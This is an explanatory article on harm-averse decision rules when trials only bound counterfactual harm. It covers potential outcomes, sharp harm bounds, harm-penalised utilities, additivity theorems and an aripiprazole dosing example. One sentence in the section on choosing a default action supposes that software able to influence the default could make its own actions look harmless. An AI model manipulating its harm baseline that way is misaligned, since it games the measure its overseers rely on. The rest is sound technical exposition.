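# Harm-averse decision rules when experiments only bound counterfactual harm

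## Background: why experiments do not reveal how many people an action harms

A harm-averse decision rule is a method of choosing between actions that gives more weight to making one person worse off than to making another better off by the same amount. The idea is old in medicine, where "first, do no harm" is still a maxim, and statisticians, economists and AI researchers have recently tried to turn it into formulas that a hospital, a government agency or a piece of software could apply to data. On one common account, an action harms a person if that person would have fared better under a default action, such as no treatment or standard care, but nobody can observe how the same person fares under both. Experiments show how often each action succeeds, but these success rates usually give only a range for how many people an action harms, so a harm-averse rule has to be applied without knowing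 the exact number.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, illustrate the problem with two treatments for a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that no doctor can foresee. A trial that randomly assigned patients to no treatment, treatment 1 or treatment 2 would find survival rates of 50%, 80% and 80%, which give no reason to prefer one treatment over the other. Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless systematically favour treatment 1, because it kills no one who would have lived without it.

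Measuring that difference requires knowing which patients die. Richens and colleagues suppose that three hidden traits determine this. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they recover without any treatment. Two in five are resistant to treatment 1, one in five are allergic to treatment 2, and the three traits are independent. A patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following tables, in percent of all patients.

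| Treatment 1 | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives with treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Dies with treatment 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

| Treatment 2 | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives with treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Dies with treatment 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

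Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies on it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, who are both robust and allergic and would have lived without treatment. It offsets this harm by saving 40% of patients, compared with 30% for treatment 1. A trial estimates the totals at the edges of the tables, which are the same in both tables.

Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients but harms only 10%, because the other allergic patients are not robust and would have died of the disease without treatment. This even split comes from the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. If the allergy occurred only in patients who are not robust, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and if it occurred only in robust patients, it would harm 20%. In all three cases, survival would be 50% without treatment and 80% with it.

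### Potential outcomes and the four types of individual

Statisticians describe such cases with potential outcomes. Y(0) is the outcome a person would have under the default action, and Y(a) is the outcome the same person would have under another action a, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Let p0 be the share of people with Y(0) = 1 and pa the share with Y(a) = 1. The average effect of the action is pa − p0, here 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for both treatments. Every person has both potential outcomes, but the doctor can observe only the one under the action taken. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a phrase that Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, trace to a 1986 paper by Holland.

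Two potential outcomes with two values each give four types of individual: the helped, who do well only under action a; the harmed, who do well only under the default action; those who do well either way; and those who do badly either way. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, arrange these types in a two-by-two table like those above and label the treatment useful, harmful, harmless or useless according to the patient's cell. Observing a patient's treatment and outcome rules out only two of the four types. A patient who survives on treatment 2 may have been saved by it or may have needed no treatment, and a patient who dies on it may have been harmed by it or may have been going to die either way.

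Testing a change on a large group of people does not remove the ambiguity, so an average effect of zero is no evidence that the change is harmless. Suppose that half of users click on a link in the standard version of a web page and half click on it in a new version. Kallus (2022) points out in *What's the Harm?* that the change may have affected no one. It may also have stopped everyone who would have clicked from clicking and made everyone else click, or done anything in between.

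Average effects within subgroups do not reveal how many people a treatment harms either. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes two subgroups of patients. In each, 40% survive without treatment and 60% survive with it. In the first subgroup, the treatment helps 20% and harms none, while 40% survive and 40% die regardless. In the second, it helps 50% and harms 30%, while 10% survive and 10% die regardless. A doctor who treats whenever the average effect in a patient's subgroup is positive would treat everyone in both subgroups, with no sign from the trial that the treatment harms anyone in the second.

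### Structural causal models and couplings

The three hidden traits in the treatment example, together with the rules for who survives, make up a small structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model by four components: unobserved background variables, variables inside the system, an equation that fixes each inside variable's value from the others and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. In the example, the background variables are robustness, resistance and allergy, and the inside variables are treatment and survival. Given a patient's background values, the equations involve no further randomness.

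An intervention replaces the equation for the treatment with a constant, for instance "everyone receives treatment 2", and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Solving the changed equations for one patient gives that patient's potential outcome. Adding up the probabilities of all background values that lead to survival gives the share of patients who would survive if everyone received treatment 2. These outcome probabilities form the interventional distribution, which a randomised trial estimates.

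Calculating the probability of harm from treatment 2 means solving the equations twice for the same background values, once with no treatment and once with treatment 2, then adding up the probabilities of the values for which the patient survives untreated but dies when treated. These patients are robust and allergic, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The calculation is easy with the model but can't be done with a trial, because a trial never observes the same patient both with and without the treatment.

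Experiments do not reveal the coupling, which is how the potential outcomes under different actions go together within individuals. In the tables, the totals are the interventional distributions and the four inner cells are the coupling. The totals leave one number undetermined. If treatment 2 harms h percent of patients, it must help 30 + h percent, while 50 − h percent survive either way and 20 − h percent die either way. No cell can be negative, so h can be any number from 0 to 20. Each value of h occurs in at least one structural causal model that gives exactly the observed survival rates. Models that give these rates are called compatible models, and the trial provides no evidence for one over another.

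Richens and colleagues prove that this freedom is general. For any outcome rates, they can build a model in which the potential outcomes under different actions are statistically independent. They then add a little probability to each cell on one diagonal of the table and subtract the same amount from each cell on the other. The row and column totals stay the same, so the interventional distributions do not change, but the harm does. In the running example, the table for treatment 2 is the independent one. Subtracting 10 points each from "harmed" and "helped" and adding 10 points to each of the two cells in which the treatment makes no difference gives the table for treatment 1.

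### Why a larger trial does not settle the matter

A larger trial would not remove the uncertainty about harm. It would reduce sampling error, the chance deviation of the observed survival rates from the true ones. But even if the trial had infinitely many patients and its results were exactly 50%, 80% and 80%, both tables would still fit perfectly, as would every other table with h from 0 to 20.

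Whether a treatment harmed a patient depends on how they would have fared without it. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups similar on average, but it does not reveal how each treated patient would have fared untreated. Better records of what happened would not reveal this either. A post-mortem might establish that a patient on treatment 2 died of an allergic reaction rather than the disease, but not whether they would have survived the disease without treatment.

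Consider two policies that treat people with the same observed characteristics differently. Kallus proved that the share of these people whom switching policies would harm can be calculated from unlimited data only if the outcome never varies under at least one of the two treatments. For example, if a disease kills every untreated patient, treatment cannot deprive anyone of a survival they would otherwise have had, so the harm is zero whatever the coupling. In medicine and policy, some people usually do well and some badly under both actions, so the data determine only a range for the share harmed.

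Bareinboim and colleagues divide causal questions into three layers: what one sees, what would happen if one acted, and what would have happened had one acted otherwise. Questions about harm belong to the third layer. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, a broader result, says that for almost all structural causal models, information from a lower layer is not enough to answer every question in a higher one. In one of their worked examples, giving everybody a drug lowers survival from 40% to 25%, and the model implies that about 2% of the patients who went untreated and died would have lived with it. The 2% is calculated from the model's equations, and no hospital could check it by experiment, because patients who have died untreated cannot then be given the drug.

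Extra assumptions can select a coupling, or at least rule some out. For example, one could assume that a treatment never makes anyone worse off. The harm is then zero, but only because the assumption already answers the question of whether the treatment does harm.

### Harm measured against a default action

The definition of harm used so far comes from the counterfactual comparative account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues modify this account only by comparing the action with a specified default action, because "not performed" is vague when the agent could have done several other things.

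The formula follows directly. Let U(0) and U(a) be the utilities, numerical measures of how well off a person is, that the same person would have under the default action and under action a. The expected harm of a is

h(a) = E[ max{0, U(0) − U(a)} ],

where E stands for the average over people. The maximum sets the term to zero for everyone who does at least as well under a, so gains to some people cannot cancel losses to others. Expected benefit is the mirror image,

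b(a) = E[ max{0, U(a) − U(0)} ].

If only survival matters and counts as 1, h(a) is the probability that a person would survive under the default action and die under a. One can also calculate it in two steps, starting from a patient who has already died. In the model with independent traits, a patient who died on treatment 2 had a 50% chance of being robust, so the harm to that patient is 0.5. One patient in five dies on treatment 2, so the expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A patient who died on treatment 1 had no chance of being robust.

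Philosophers dispute the comparative account. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take up two objections that the philosopher Bradley considered very serious. The first is preemption. Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him strikes his body. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong. Treatment 2 raises the same difficulty. Half of the 20% of patients it kills would have died of the disease, so the account does not count them as harmed. Anyone who feels that the treatment harms all the patients it kills shares the objection.

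The second objection is that the simple formula counts some failures to benefit as harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues respond by comparing outcomes with a default level of utility and by using a more refined notion of cause. Richens and colleagues take "no gift" as the default action in the golf-club case, and for cases like the heart attack they offer a version of their measure that follows particular causal paths. For a single decision with one outcome, the simple formula is the usual starting point, and most statistical work on harm derives bounds for it.

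Some statisticians would rather drop the comparison within individuals. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, defend an "interventionist" definition, on which a treatment is harmful if it lowers expected utility relative to standard care. A trial can test for this kind of harm, and here neither treatment is harmful, because both raise survival from 50% to 80%. But the definition cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, which was the point of the exercise. The tables also may not describe anything real, because they presuppose that each patient has a fixed outcome under each action, which Wu and Wang list as an assumption. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, recounts the dispute between Pearl, who assumes that individual counterfactuals always have a realistic interpretation, and Dawid, who holds that in many cases they have none and are then meaningless.

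### Average effect as benefit minus harm

Expected benefit and expected harm are linked by an identity that explains why ordinary decision methods overlook harm. For any single person, at most one of the two maxima in the formulas is above zero, and subtracting the harm term from the benefit term leaves U(a) − U(0). Averaging over everybody gives

E[U(a)] − E[U(0)] = b(a) − h(a).

When the outcome is either good or bad, the left side of the identity is the average effect pa − p0. For treatment 1 the identity is 0.3 = 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2 it is 0.3 = 0.4 − 0.1. The left side depends only on the interventional distributions, so a trial can estimate it. Both terms on the right depend on the coupling. From one compatible model to another, benefit and harm rise or fall by the same amount, so their difference stays the same.

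An agent that maximises expected utility, which in this example means the survival rate, is indifferent between the two treatments. Among 1,000 patients, treatment 1 saves 300 and harms none, while treatment 2 saves 400 and kills 100 others. The extra hundred saved offset the hundred killed. In general, if one action brings K more units of benefit than another and also K more units of harm, the two have the same expected utility, however large K is. Richens and colleagues conclude that such an agent is willing to increase harm whenever an equal increase in benefit comes with it. A more cautious function of the survival rates would not do better, since any quantity computed from those rates alone is the same for both treatments.

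An agent will therefore prefer treatment 1 only if it counts harm separately, for example by subtracting an extra penalty λ for each unit of harm.

### The decision problem

With such a penalty in the objective, the trial no longer determines the objective's value. Koch and colleagues call this a central criticism of utilities that depend on more than one potential outcome. They cite Koch and Imai's result that experiments fix the expected value of such a utility only if it is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate terms for the separate potential outcomes. A harm penalty is not additive, because it applies when Y(0) is good and Y(a) is bad in the same person, and no sum of separate terms can express that. Rewriting the objective therefore does not solve the problem, since the trial does not determine the value of any objective that distinguishes treatment 1 from treatment 2.

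A doctor with both tables could choose easily, but a doctor with only the trial results knows just that survival is 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment. These rates are compatible with models in which treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, models in which those figures are reversed, and models in which neither treatment harms anyone. If no treatment is the default, withholding treatment harms no one by definition, but half of the patients die. A computer program that recommends treatments from the same survival rates has the same problem.

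The problem is to choose an action when each action's success rate is the same in every compatible model but the amount of harm it does varies between models. The two treatments are the running example from here on. No treatment is the default action, and p0 = 0.5 and pa = 0.8 for each treatment.

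## Setting the default action and the weight on harm

The designer of a harm-averse rule has to choose a default action and how much extra weight to give harm, and the data don't determine either choice. These two choices fix the objective, and its form determines whether the designer can apply the rule with a trial alone or also needs bounds on harm.

### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to the practitioner, just as anyone who reports a treatment effect has to name the comparison treatment. They offer no general method for choosing a default, but point out that ordinary statements about harm usually imply one. Someone who asks whether a medicine is harmful probably has a placebo or no treatment in mind. In a negligence case, the natural comparison is with standard clinical practice. The default can also be a policy already in use, which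 may assign different treatments to different patients or choose treatments at random.

Suppose that a patient with the disease from the running example goes untreated and dies. If a passing bystander with no duty of care failed to treat the patient, the default is no treatment, so the bystander did no harm. If a doctor whose guidelines required treatment 1 failed to treat the patient, the default is treatment 1. In the model with three hidden traits, 60% of the patients who die untreated would have survived on treatment 1, so the doctor's expected harm to this patient is 0.6, even though the doctor and the bystander did the same thing with the same result.

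The same model gives the harm of each action against each possible default, in percent of all patients:

| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 10 | 16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment, but compared with treatment 2 it harms the 16% of patients who would die on treatment 1 and are not allergic to treatment 2. If treatment 2 is a hospital's standard care, switching to treatment 1 leaves survival at 80% but counts as harming 16% of patients, so a harm-averse doctor would stay with treatment 2. The rule favours whatever is already in place, even a treatment that kills some patients through an allergic reaction.

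The diagonal entries are zero because no action can be worse than itself. Beckers and colleagues object that when the standard treatment is the default, it counts as harmless even if it unintentionally hurts a patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline and doesn't imply moral approval. If a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of the allergy, Richens and colleagues would compare the death with the outcome under no treatment. That works for judging a past case, where the comparison can be chosen to suit the question, but a decision rule must have its default set before anyone knows how the case turns out.

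One could try to avoid choosing a default action by comparing each patient's outcome with the best outcome any available action would have given that patient. According to Richens and colleagues, the quantitative measure of harm that Beckers and colleagues propose works roughly this way. Both treatments in the running example then harm 16% of patients, so they no longer differ in harm. Richens and colleagues add that medicine normally describes a drug's harms relative to a control group, not to the ideal treatment for each patient.

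Leaving things as they are is often a convenient default for software that acts on someone's behalf, but software that can influence what happens by default could make its own actions look harmless.

### The harm-penalised utility

With the default in place, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from ordinary utility. The harm-penalised utility is

V = U − λh,

where h is the harm and λ is the harm aversion. On average, action a is then worth E[U(a)] − λh(a). Because average utility equals the default's utility plus benefit minus harm, this is the same as

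E[U(0)] + b(a) − (1 + λ)h(a),

so one unit of harm cancels 1 + λ units of benefit. At λ = 0, the agent maximises ordinary expected utility.

In the running example, if the default is no treatment, then no treatment is worth 0.5, treatment 1 is worth 0.8 and treatment 2 is worth 0.8 − 0.1λ. Treatment 1 is therefore better than treatment 2 for any positive λ. If the hospital has only treatment 2, a doctor who knows the model should use it when λ is below 3, because its net benefit of 0.3 over no treatment is then greater than the harm penalty of 0.1λ. At λ = 3, each patient harmed counts four times as much as each patient saved, so the 10% harmed exactly offset the 40% saved.

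Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with a positive λ never chooses an action if another action has at least the same expected utility and does less harm. They show with an example that ordinary risk aversion gives no such guarantee. Alice has invested $80, and her return is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

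An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance rescales or cancels the investment and never makes the clever trade, whatever the size of the penalty, because the penalty also covers market swings that Alice would have faced anyway. If the default is to leave the investment alone, the clever trade does no harm, and a harm-averse assistant chooses it once λ exceeds about 12. Below that, it also multiplies the investment by 20, so a positive λ is not enough to make an agent cautious.

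Harm to Alice can be calculated exactly, so no bounds are needed. The market return is the same whatever the assistant does, and anyone who observes it can work out what Alice would have received under the default. For patients, no similar observation shows what would have happened under the default.

### The asymmetric utilities

Ben-Michael and colleagues reach nearly the same objective from the four types of individual. They give each type a gain or loss from treatment, measured against leaving the person untreated:

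| | Would do well untreated | Would do badly untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Does well treated | Harmless: −c | Useful: u_g − c |
| Does badly treated | Harmful: −u_l − c | Useless: −c |

Here u_g is the gain from a useful treatment, u_l is the loss from a harmful one, and c is a burden that treatment places on everyone who receives it. A doctor who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one sets u_l above u_g.

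To compare this with the harm-penalised utility, let h be the share of people whom treatment harms. The share it helps is then p1 − p0 + h, because the average effect is the share helped minus the share harmed. Treating is worth u_g times the share helped, minus u_l times the share harmed, minus c. Substituting gives

u_g(p1 − p0) − (u_l − u_g)h − c.

With u_g = 1, u_l = 1 + λ and c = 0, this becomes

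(p1 − p0) − λh.

The harm-penalised utility gives the same result. Treating is worth p1 − λh, and not treating is worth p0 because the default does no harm. The difference is (p1 − p0) − λh. When c is zero, only the ratio of u_l to u_g matters, and λ = u_l/u_g − 1. For example, u_g = 0.8 and u_l = 1 give λ = 0.25.

The two objectives can differ if a designer subtracts c from the utility of everyone treated to reflect the burden of treatment. A patient who would have survived anyway is then slightly worse off with treatment, which counts as harm under the formula of Richens and colleagues. The penalty therefore applies to c as well, making the patient's loss (1 + λ)c instead of c.

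They can also differ when outcomes lie on a scale. In the *Supplement to “Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities”*, Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for any patient who ends up worse off, whatever the size of the loss. The harm-penalised utility increases the penalty in proportion to the loss, so a patient who ends up 30 points worse on a symptom scale counts 30 times as much as one who ends up one point worse. A designer who cares about severity would prefer the harm-penalised utility, while the fixed penalty suits someone who mainly wants to limit how many people are worse off.

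Neither approach supplies a value for λ. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave the utilities to the decision-maker. They allow u_g to exceed u_l, which makes failing to save someone worse than causing a death. This corresponds to a negative λ, which Richens and colleagues call "harm seeking". Some statisticians doubt that such preferences are coherent, though Koch and colleagues give them an axiomatic foundation.

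### The oracle rule

The best rule follows directly for anyone who knows the true coupling. Acting is worth (p1 − p0) − λh more than the default, so one should act if and only if

p1 − p0 ≥ λh.

Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the oracle policy and apply it separately to each group of people with the same observed characteristics. In their general notation, the average effect must reach h(u_l − u_g)/u_g + c/u_g. The policy requires knowing what share of each group the treatment would harm, but not which individuals.

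The average effect is 20 points in both of Wu and Wang's subgroups, but the treatment harms nobody in the first and 30% of patients in the second. Unlike the usual rule, the oracle treats the first subgroup at any λ but the second only if 0.2 is at least 0.3λ, so λ can be no more than about 0.67. Ben-Michael and colleagues plot a similar case in which the treatment improves outcomes for almost every value of a patient characteristic. With λ = 0.25, the oracle still withholds it over a range of values where the share harmed is high.

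A doctor with only trial results can't follow this rule. With λ = 2, for example, the oracle gives treatment 2 if it harms at most 15% of patients, but the trial results are compatible with any share from 0% to 20%.

### Which objectives a trial can evaluate

A different objective helps only if a trial can evaluate it. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which objectives meet this condition. They write the objective as a loss, or negative utility, that may depend on the chosen action a and on all the potential outcomes. A policy's risk is its average loss. They assume that, among people with the same observed characteristics, treatment was as good as random and everyone had some chance of receiving each action.

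A loss is additive if it has the form

loss(a; y_0, y_1, …) = w(y_0, y_1, …) + ω_0(a, y_0) + ω_1(a, y_1) + …

The term w can be any function of the potential outcomes, but it must not depend on the action. Each of the other terms can depend on the action and only one potential outcome.

Koch and Imai prove that data of this kind determine the difference in risk between every pair of policies if and only if the loss is additive. Additivity is sufficient because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and a trial estimates the average of any term that involves a single potential outcome. The term w depends on the coupling, but it is the same for every action, so it cancels when one compares policies. The data determine the risk itself only if one can write the loss without w.

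The other direction rules out the harm penalty. With two actions and a binary outcome, moving equal shares of people from the "useful" and "harmful" types to the "harmless" and "useless" types changes the coupling but not the success rates. If the trial is to determine which action is better, this move must not change the value of treating. The gains from treating the useful and harmful types must therefore have the same sum as the gains from treating the harmless and useless types. Under the harm penalty, the first sum is 1 − (1 + λ) = −λ and the second is 0, so they are equal only if λ is zero.

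Koch and Imai illustrate the requirement with two populations. In one, half the people do well and half do badly whether or not they are treated. In the other, treatment helps half and harms half. An additive loss requires the same recommendation for both. A harm-averse doctor would be indifferent to a free treatment in the first population and would refuse it in the second.

Additive losses can still include some comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. A doctor might count it as a mistake to treat someone who would have survived untreated. This loss depends only on the chosen action and Y(0), so a trial can evaluate it. But it penalises unnecessary treatment whether or not it did any damage. In the running example, half of the patients would have survived untreated, so the penalty is the same for treatment 1 and treatment 2.

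Koch and Imai show that with only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies exactly as some standard loss does, meaning a loss that depends only on the action and its actual outcome. The only comparison is between acting and not acting, and an additive loss splits it into one term for Y(1) and another for Y(0). One can assign each term to the action that produces that outcome. For example, regret about the action not taken becomes a larger or smaller reward for the outcome that did occur.

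With three or more actions, an additive loss can include penalties that no standard loss can reproduce in general. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. One such penalty is for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. In their numerical example, detention is always the best choice under the standard loss, but release becomes the best choice when the penalty for needless harshness is large enough. The judge may also want an extra penalty when an arrestee commits a crime after release that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two potential outcomes of the same person, so it fails the test, as the harm penalty does.

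The theorem has one notable exception, when outcomes are binary and moving from the default to any other action never makes anyone worse off. Every loss is then additive over the types of people that remain, but there is no harm to penalise.

A designer who wants to penalise harm itself must therefore either assume a structural model or work with a range of values for harm.

### The aripiprazole dose study

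Richens and colleagues assumed a model when they applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a dose-response curve from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which pooled five randomised trials in schizoaffective patients. Each trial compared a placebo with at least two doses and measured improvement on a 30-item symptom scale. The pooled curve peaks at 19.32 mg a day, where patients improve by 10.4 points more than on placebo. It is fairly flat near the top, and 10.43 mg gives 80% of the maximum effect.

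To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues turned this curve into a structural causal model whose two coefficients vary randomly. They set the default at a dose of zero and used symptom improvement as the utility. The dose with the highest harm-penalised utility fell from 19.3 mg a day at λ = 0 to 17.3 mg at λ = 100. They consider a large λ appropriate here because medical treatment requires a high ratio of benefit to harm.

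Near the peak, a higher dose adds little benefit but a lot of harm. Richens and colleagues report that a dose below the peak can reduce harm by 90% while reducing the effect by only 2%. Their formula and parameters put that dose at roughly 16 mg a day. The best dose at λ = 100 is 17.3 mg, which gives about 77% less harm for about 1% less effect.

It takes such a large λ to move the dose by 2 mg because the harm is very small. The same formula implies that only about 4 in 1,000 patients do worse on 19.3 mg than on no drug, and that the expected harm is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale.

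These figures depend on an assumption about the coupling that the trials cannot support. Crippa and Orsini worked with group averages, and their coefficients vary between studies. Richens and colleagues treat that variation as if it were variation in how individual patients respond. They also assume that the remaining noise in a patient's outcome is the same at every dose, so it cancels when they compare the drug with no drug.

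Other assumptions give very different results. The standard deviation of improvement within the trial groups ranged from about 18 to 29 points. Suppose improvement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 points on both the drug and placebo, and a patient's outcome on one is independent of their outcome on the other. With the same average effect of 10.4 points, about 38% of patients would then do worse on the drug than on placebo, and the expected harm would be about 9.5 points. If instead every patient improved by exactly 10.4 points more on the drug, the harm would be zero. A trial would produce the same distribution of results in both cases.

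The fall to 17.3 mg and the 90% reduction in harm are therefore results for one assumed model, and they may not hold across the other models compatible with the data. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the structural model is known. When it is not, they suggest using the largest harm compatible with the data in the penalty, which ensures that the agent never accepts a worse ratio of harm to benefit than λ permits.

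## Computing the range of harm and narrowing it

If the outcome is either good or bad, a two-by-two table is enough to find the largest and smallest harm among all compatible models. A designer who wants to penalise the largest possible harm therefore need not search through every model.

### Binary outcomes

Suppose that an action harms a share h of people. The success rates p0 and p1 then determine the rest of the table:

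| | Would do well under the default | Would do badly under the default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well under the action | p0 − h | p1 − p0 + h | p1 |
| Does badly under the action | h | 1 − p1 − h | 1 − p1 |
| Total | p0 | 1 − p0 | 1 |

No cell can be negative, so h must be at least 0 and at least p0 − p1, and at most p0 and at most 1 − p1. The harm range is therefore

max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

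The left end is H_low and the right end is H_high. An action can harm only people who would have done well without it and who do badly with it, so the share harmed can't exceed the share of people in either group. In the running example, the range for each treatment is 0 to min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2.

Two cases show that harm can reach both ends of its range. In both, each person has a random number between 0 and 1 and does well under the default if that number is below p0. In the first case, people do well under the action if their numbers are below p1. Everyone who succeeds under the less successful option then also succeeds under the other, so the harm is H_low. In the second case, people do well under the action if their numbers are above 1 − p1. The people who do badly under the action and the people who do well under the default are then both those with the lowest numbers, so the two groups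 overlap as much as possible and the harm is H_high. In the running example, the second case means that everyone with a number below 0.2 would die on the treatment and survive without it.

Mixtures of these two couplings give every value in between. The range is sharp, meaning that no narrower range would cover every compatible model. Its limits are Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with first deriving them for harm, in 2004.

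The width of the range equals the smallest of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1. If only one treated patient in a thousand dies, the treatment can't have harmed more than one in a thousand. The range is widest when both actions succeed half the time, as in Kallus's web page example.

### Numerical and ordered outcomes

When outcomes lie on a scale, expected harm depends on how much people lose as well as how many lose. Suppose two people would score 0 and 10 under the default, and the action produces scores of 1 and 11. If the person with 0 moves to 1 and the person with 10 moves to 11, both gain a point and there is no harm. If the person with 10 drops to 1 and the person with 0 rises to 11, one loses 9 points and the other gains 11. The total gain is 2 points in both cases, but the second case includes 9 points of harm because one person's gain does not offset another's loss.

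This works for any two people. Pairing the higher default outcome with the lower outcome under the action spreads the individual changes further apart without altering their sum, which can increase the total loss but never reduce it. Expected harm is therefore largest when the order is completely reversed, so that the person who would do best under the default does worst under the action. It is smallest when everyone keeps their rank. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, give the maximum as

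H_high = ∫ max{0, Q0(1 − u) − Q1(u)} du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Q0(u) is the outcome that a share u of people would fall below under the default, and Q1(u) is the same for the action.

Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 under the default and 1 under the action. If everyone keeps their rank, each person gains exactly 1 and the harm is 0. If the ranks are reversed, a person who would score z under the default scores 1 − z under the action, and so loses 2z − 1 if z is above 0.5. About 31% of people then lose, and the expected harm is about 0.40. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected harm is about 0.20.

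These are special cases of one formula. If the two outcomes are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a person's loss is normal with mean −1 and standard deviation s = √(2(1 − ρ)), and the expected harm is

sφ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.08.

In the aripiprazole example with normally distributed improvement, reversing the order raises the expected harm to about 15 points, from about 9.5 under independence.

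A designer who applies a fixed penalty for each person harmed needs the range for the share harmed, and a different coupling gives its maximum. In the example with means of 0 and 1, about 69% of people would score below 0.5 under the default and 31% under the action. At least 38% must therefore move from below 0.5 to above it, and the action does not harm them. The remaining 62% could all lose, most of them only slightly. This coupling harms twice as many people as reversing the order does, but the expected harm is smaller. Kallus proves that checking every threshold in this way gives the sharp limits on the share harmed.

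The thresholds also work for ordered categories such as "worse", "unchanged" and "better", which have no numerical distances between them. Zhang, Luo and He (2026), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes*, set out the limits for the share of people who benefit, and exchanging the two actions gives the limits for harm. With categories numbered from 0 upwards and j running over all of them,

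H_low = max over j of [P(Y(0) ≥ j) − P(Y(1) ≥ j)]

H_high = 1 + min over j of [P(Y(0) ≥ j + 1) − P(Y(1) ≥ j)].

Suppose that 30%, 40% and 30% of people fall in the bottom, middle and top categories under the default, and 20%, 40% and 40% under the action. Slightly more people reach at least the middle category under the action, and slightly more reach the top, but the action may still harm up to half of the people. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) extends such limits to observational data and to trials where some participants do not take their assigned treatment.

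### Dividing people by observed characteristics

The range often narrows when the trial records characteristics that predict the outcome. Suppose half of the patients in the running example have a mild form of the disease and half have a severe form. Mild cases have a 90% survival rate with or without treatment. Severe cases have a survival rate of 10% without treatment and 70% with it. Overall survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with it. The largest possible harm is min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1 for mild cases and min(0.1, 0.3) = 0.1 for severe cases, so it is 0.1 overall, compared with 0.2 from the pooled rates.

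The pooled figure is too high because it is calculated as if everyone who dies on the treatment would have lived without it. Severe cases who die on the treatment make up 15% of all patients, but severe cases who would survive untreated make up only 5%, so at least 10% must be severe cases who die either way. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, note that such information narrows the range even for a new patient whose characteristics nobody has recorded.

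Some characteristics do not narrow the range. H_high falls only if p0 is below 1 − p1 in some groups and above it in others, and H_low rises only if the action improves the average outcome in some groups and worsens it in others. In both of Wu and Wang's subgroups, survival is 40% untreated and 60% treated, so the range is 0 to 40% in each, although the true harm is zero in one and 30% in the other.

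If p0(x) and p1(x) are the success rates among people with characteristics x, the limits are

H_low = average of max{0, p0(x) − p1(x)}

H_high = average of min{p0(x), 1 − p1(x)}.

Kallus proves that these limits are sharp, so nobody can narrow the range further with the same data unless they make another assumption. In a simulation with seven characteristics, the range shrank from between 0 and 50% to a single value of 25% as the characteristics became better predictors. The result and Koch and Imai's theorem require the same conditions on how people came to be treated. Randomisation ensures these conditions in a trial, but researchers using observational data have to assume them.

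With many characteristics, hardly any two people are alike, so analysts have to estimate the success rates with a statistical model. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows that sorting people into four groups, by which of p0, 1 − p0, p1 and 1 − p1 is largest for them, is enough to obtain the sharp range. But sorting them correctly still requires good estimates of those probabilities.

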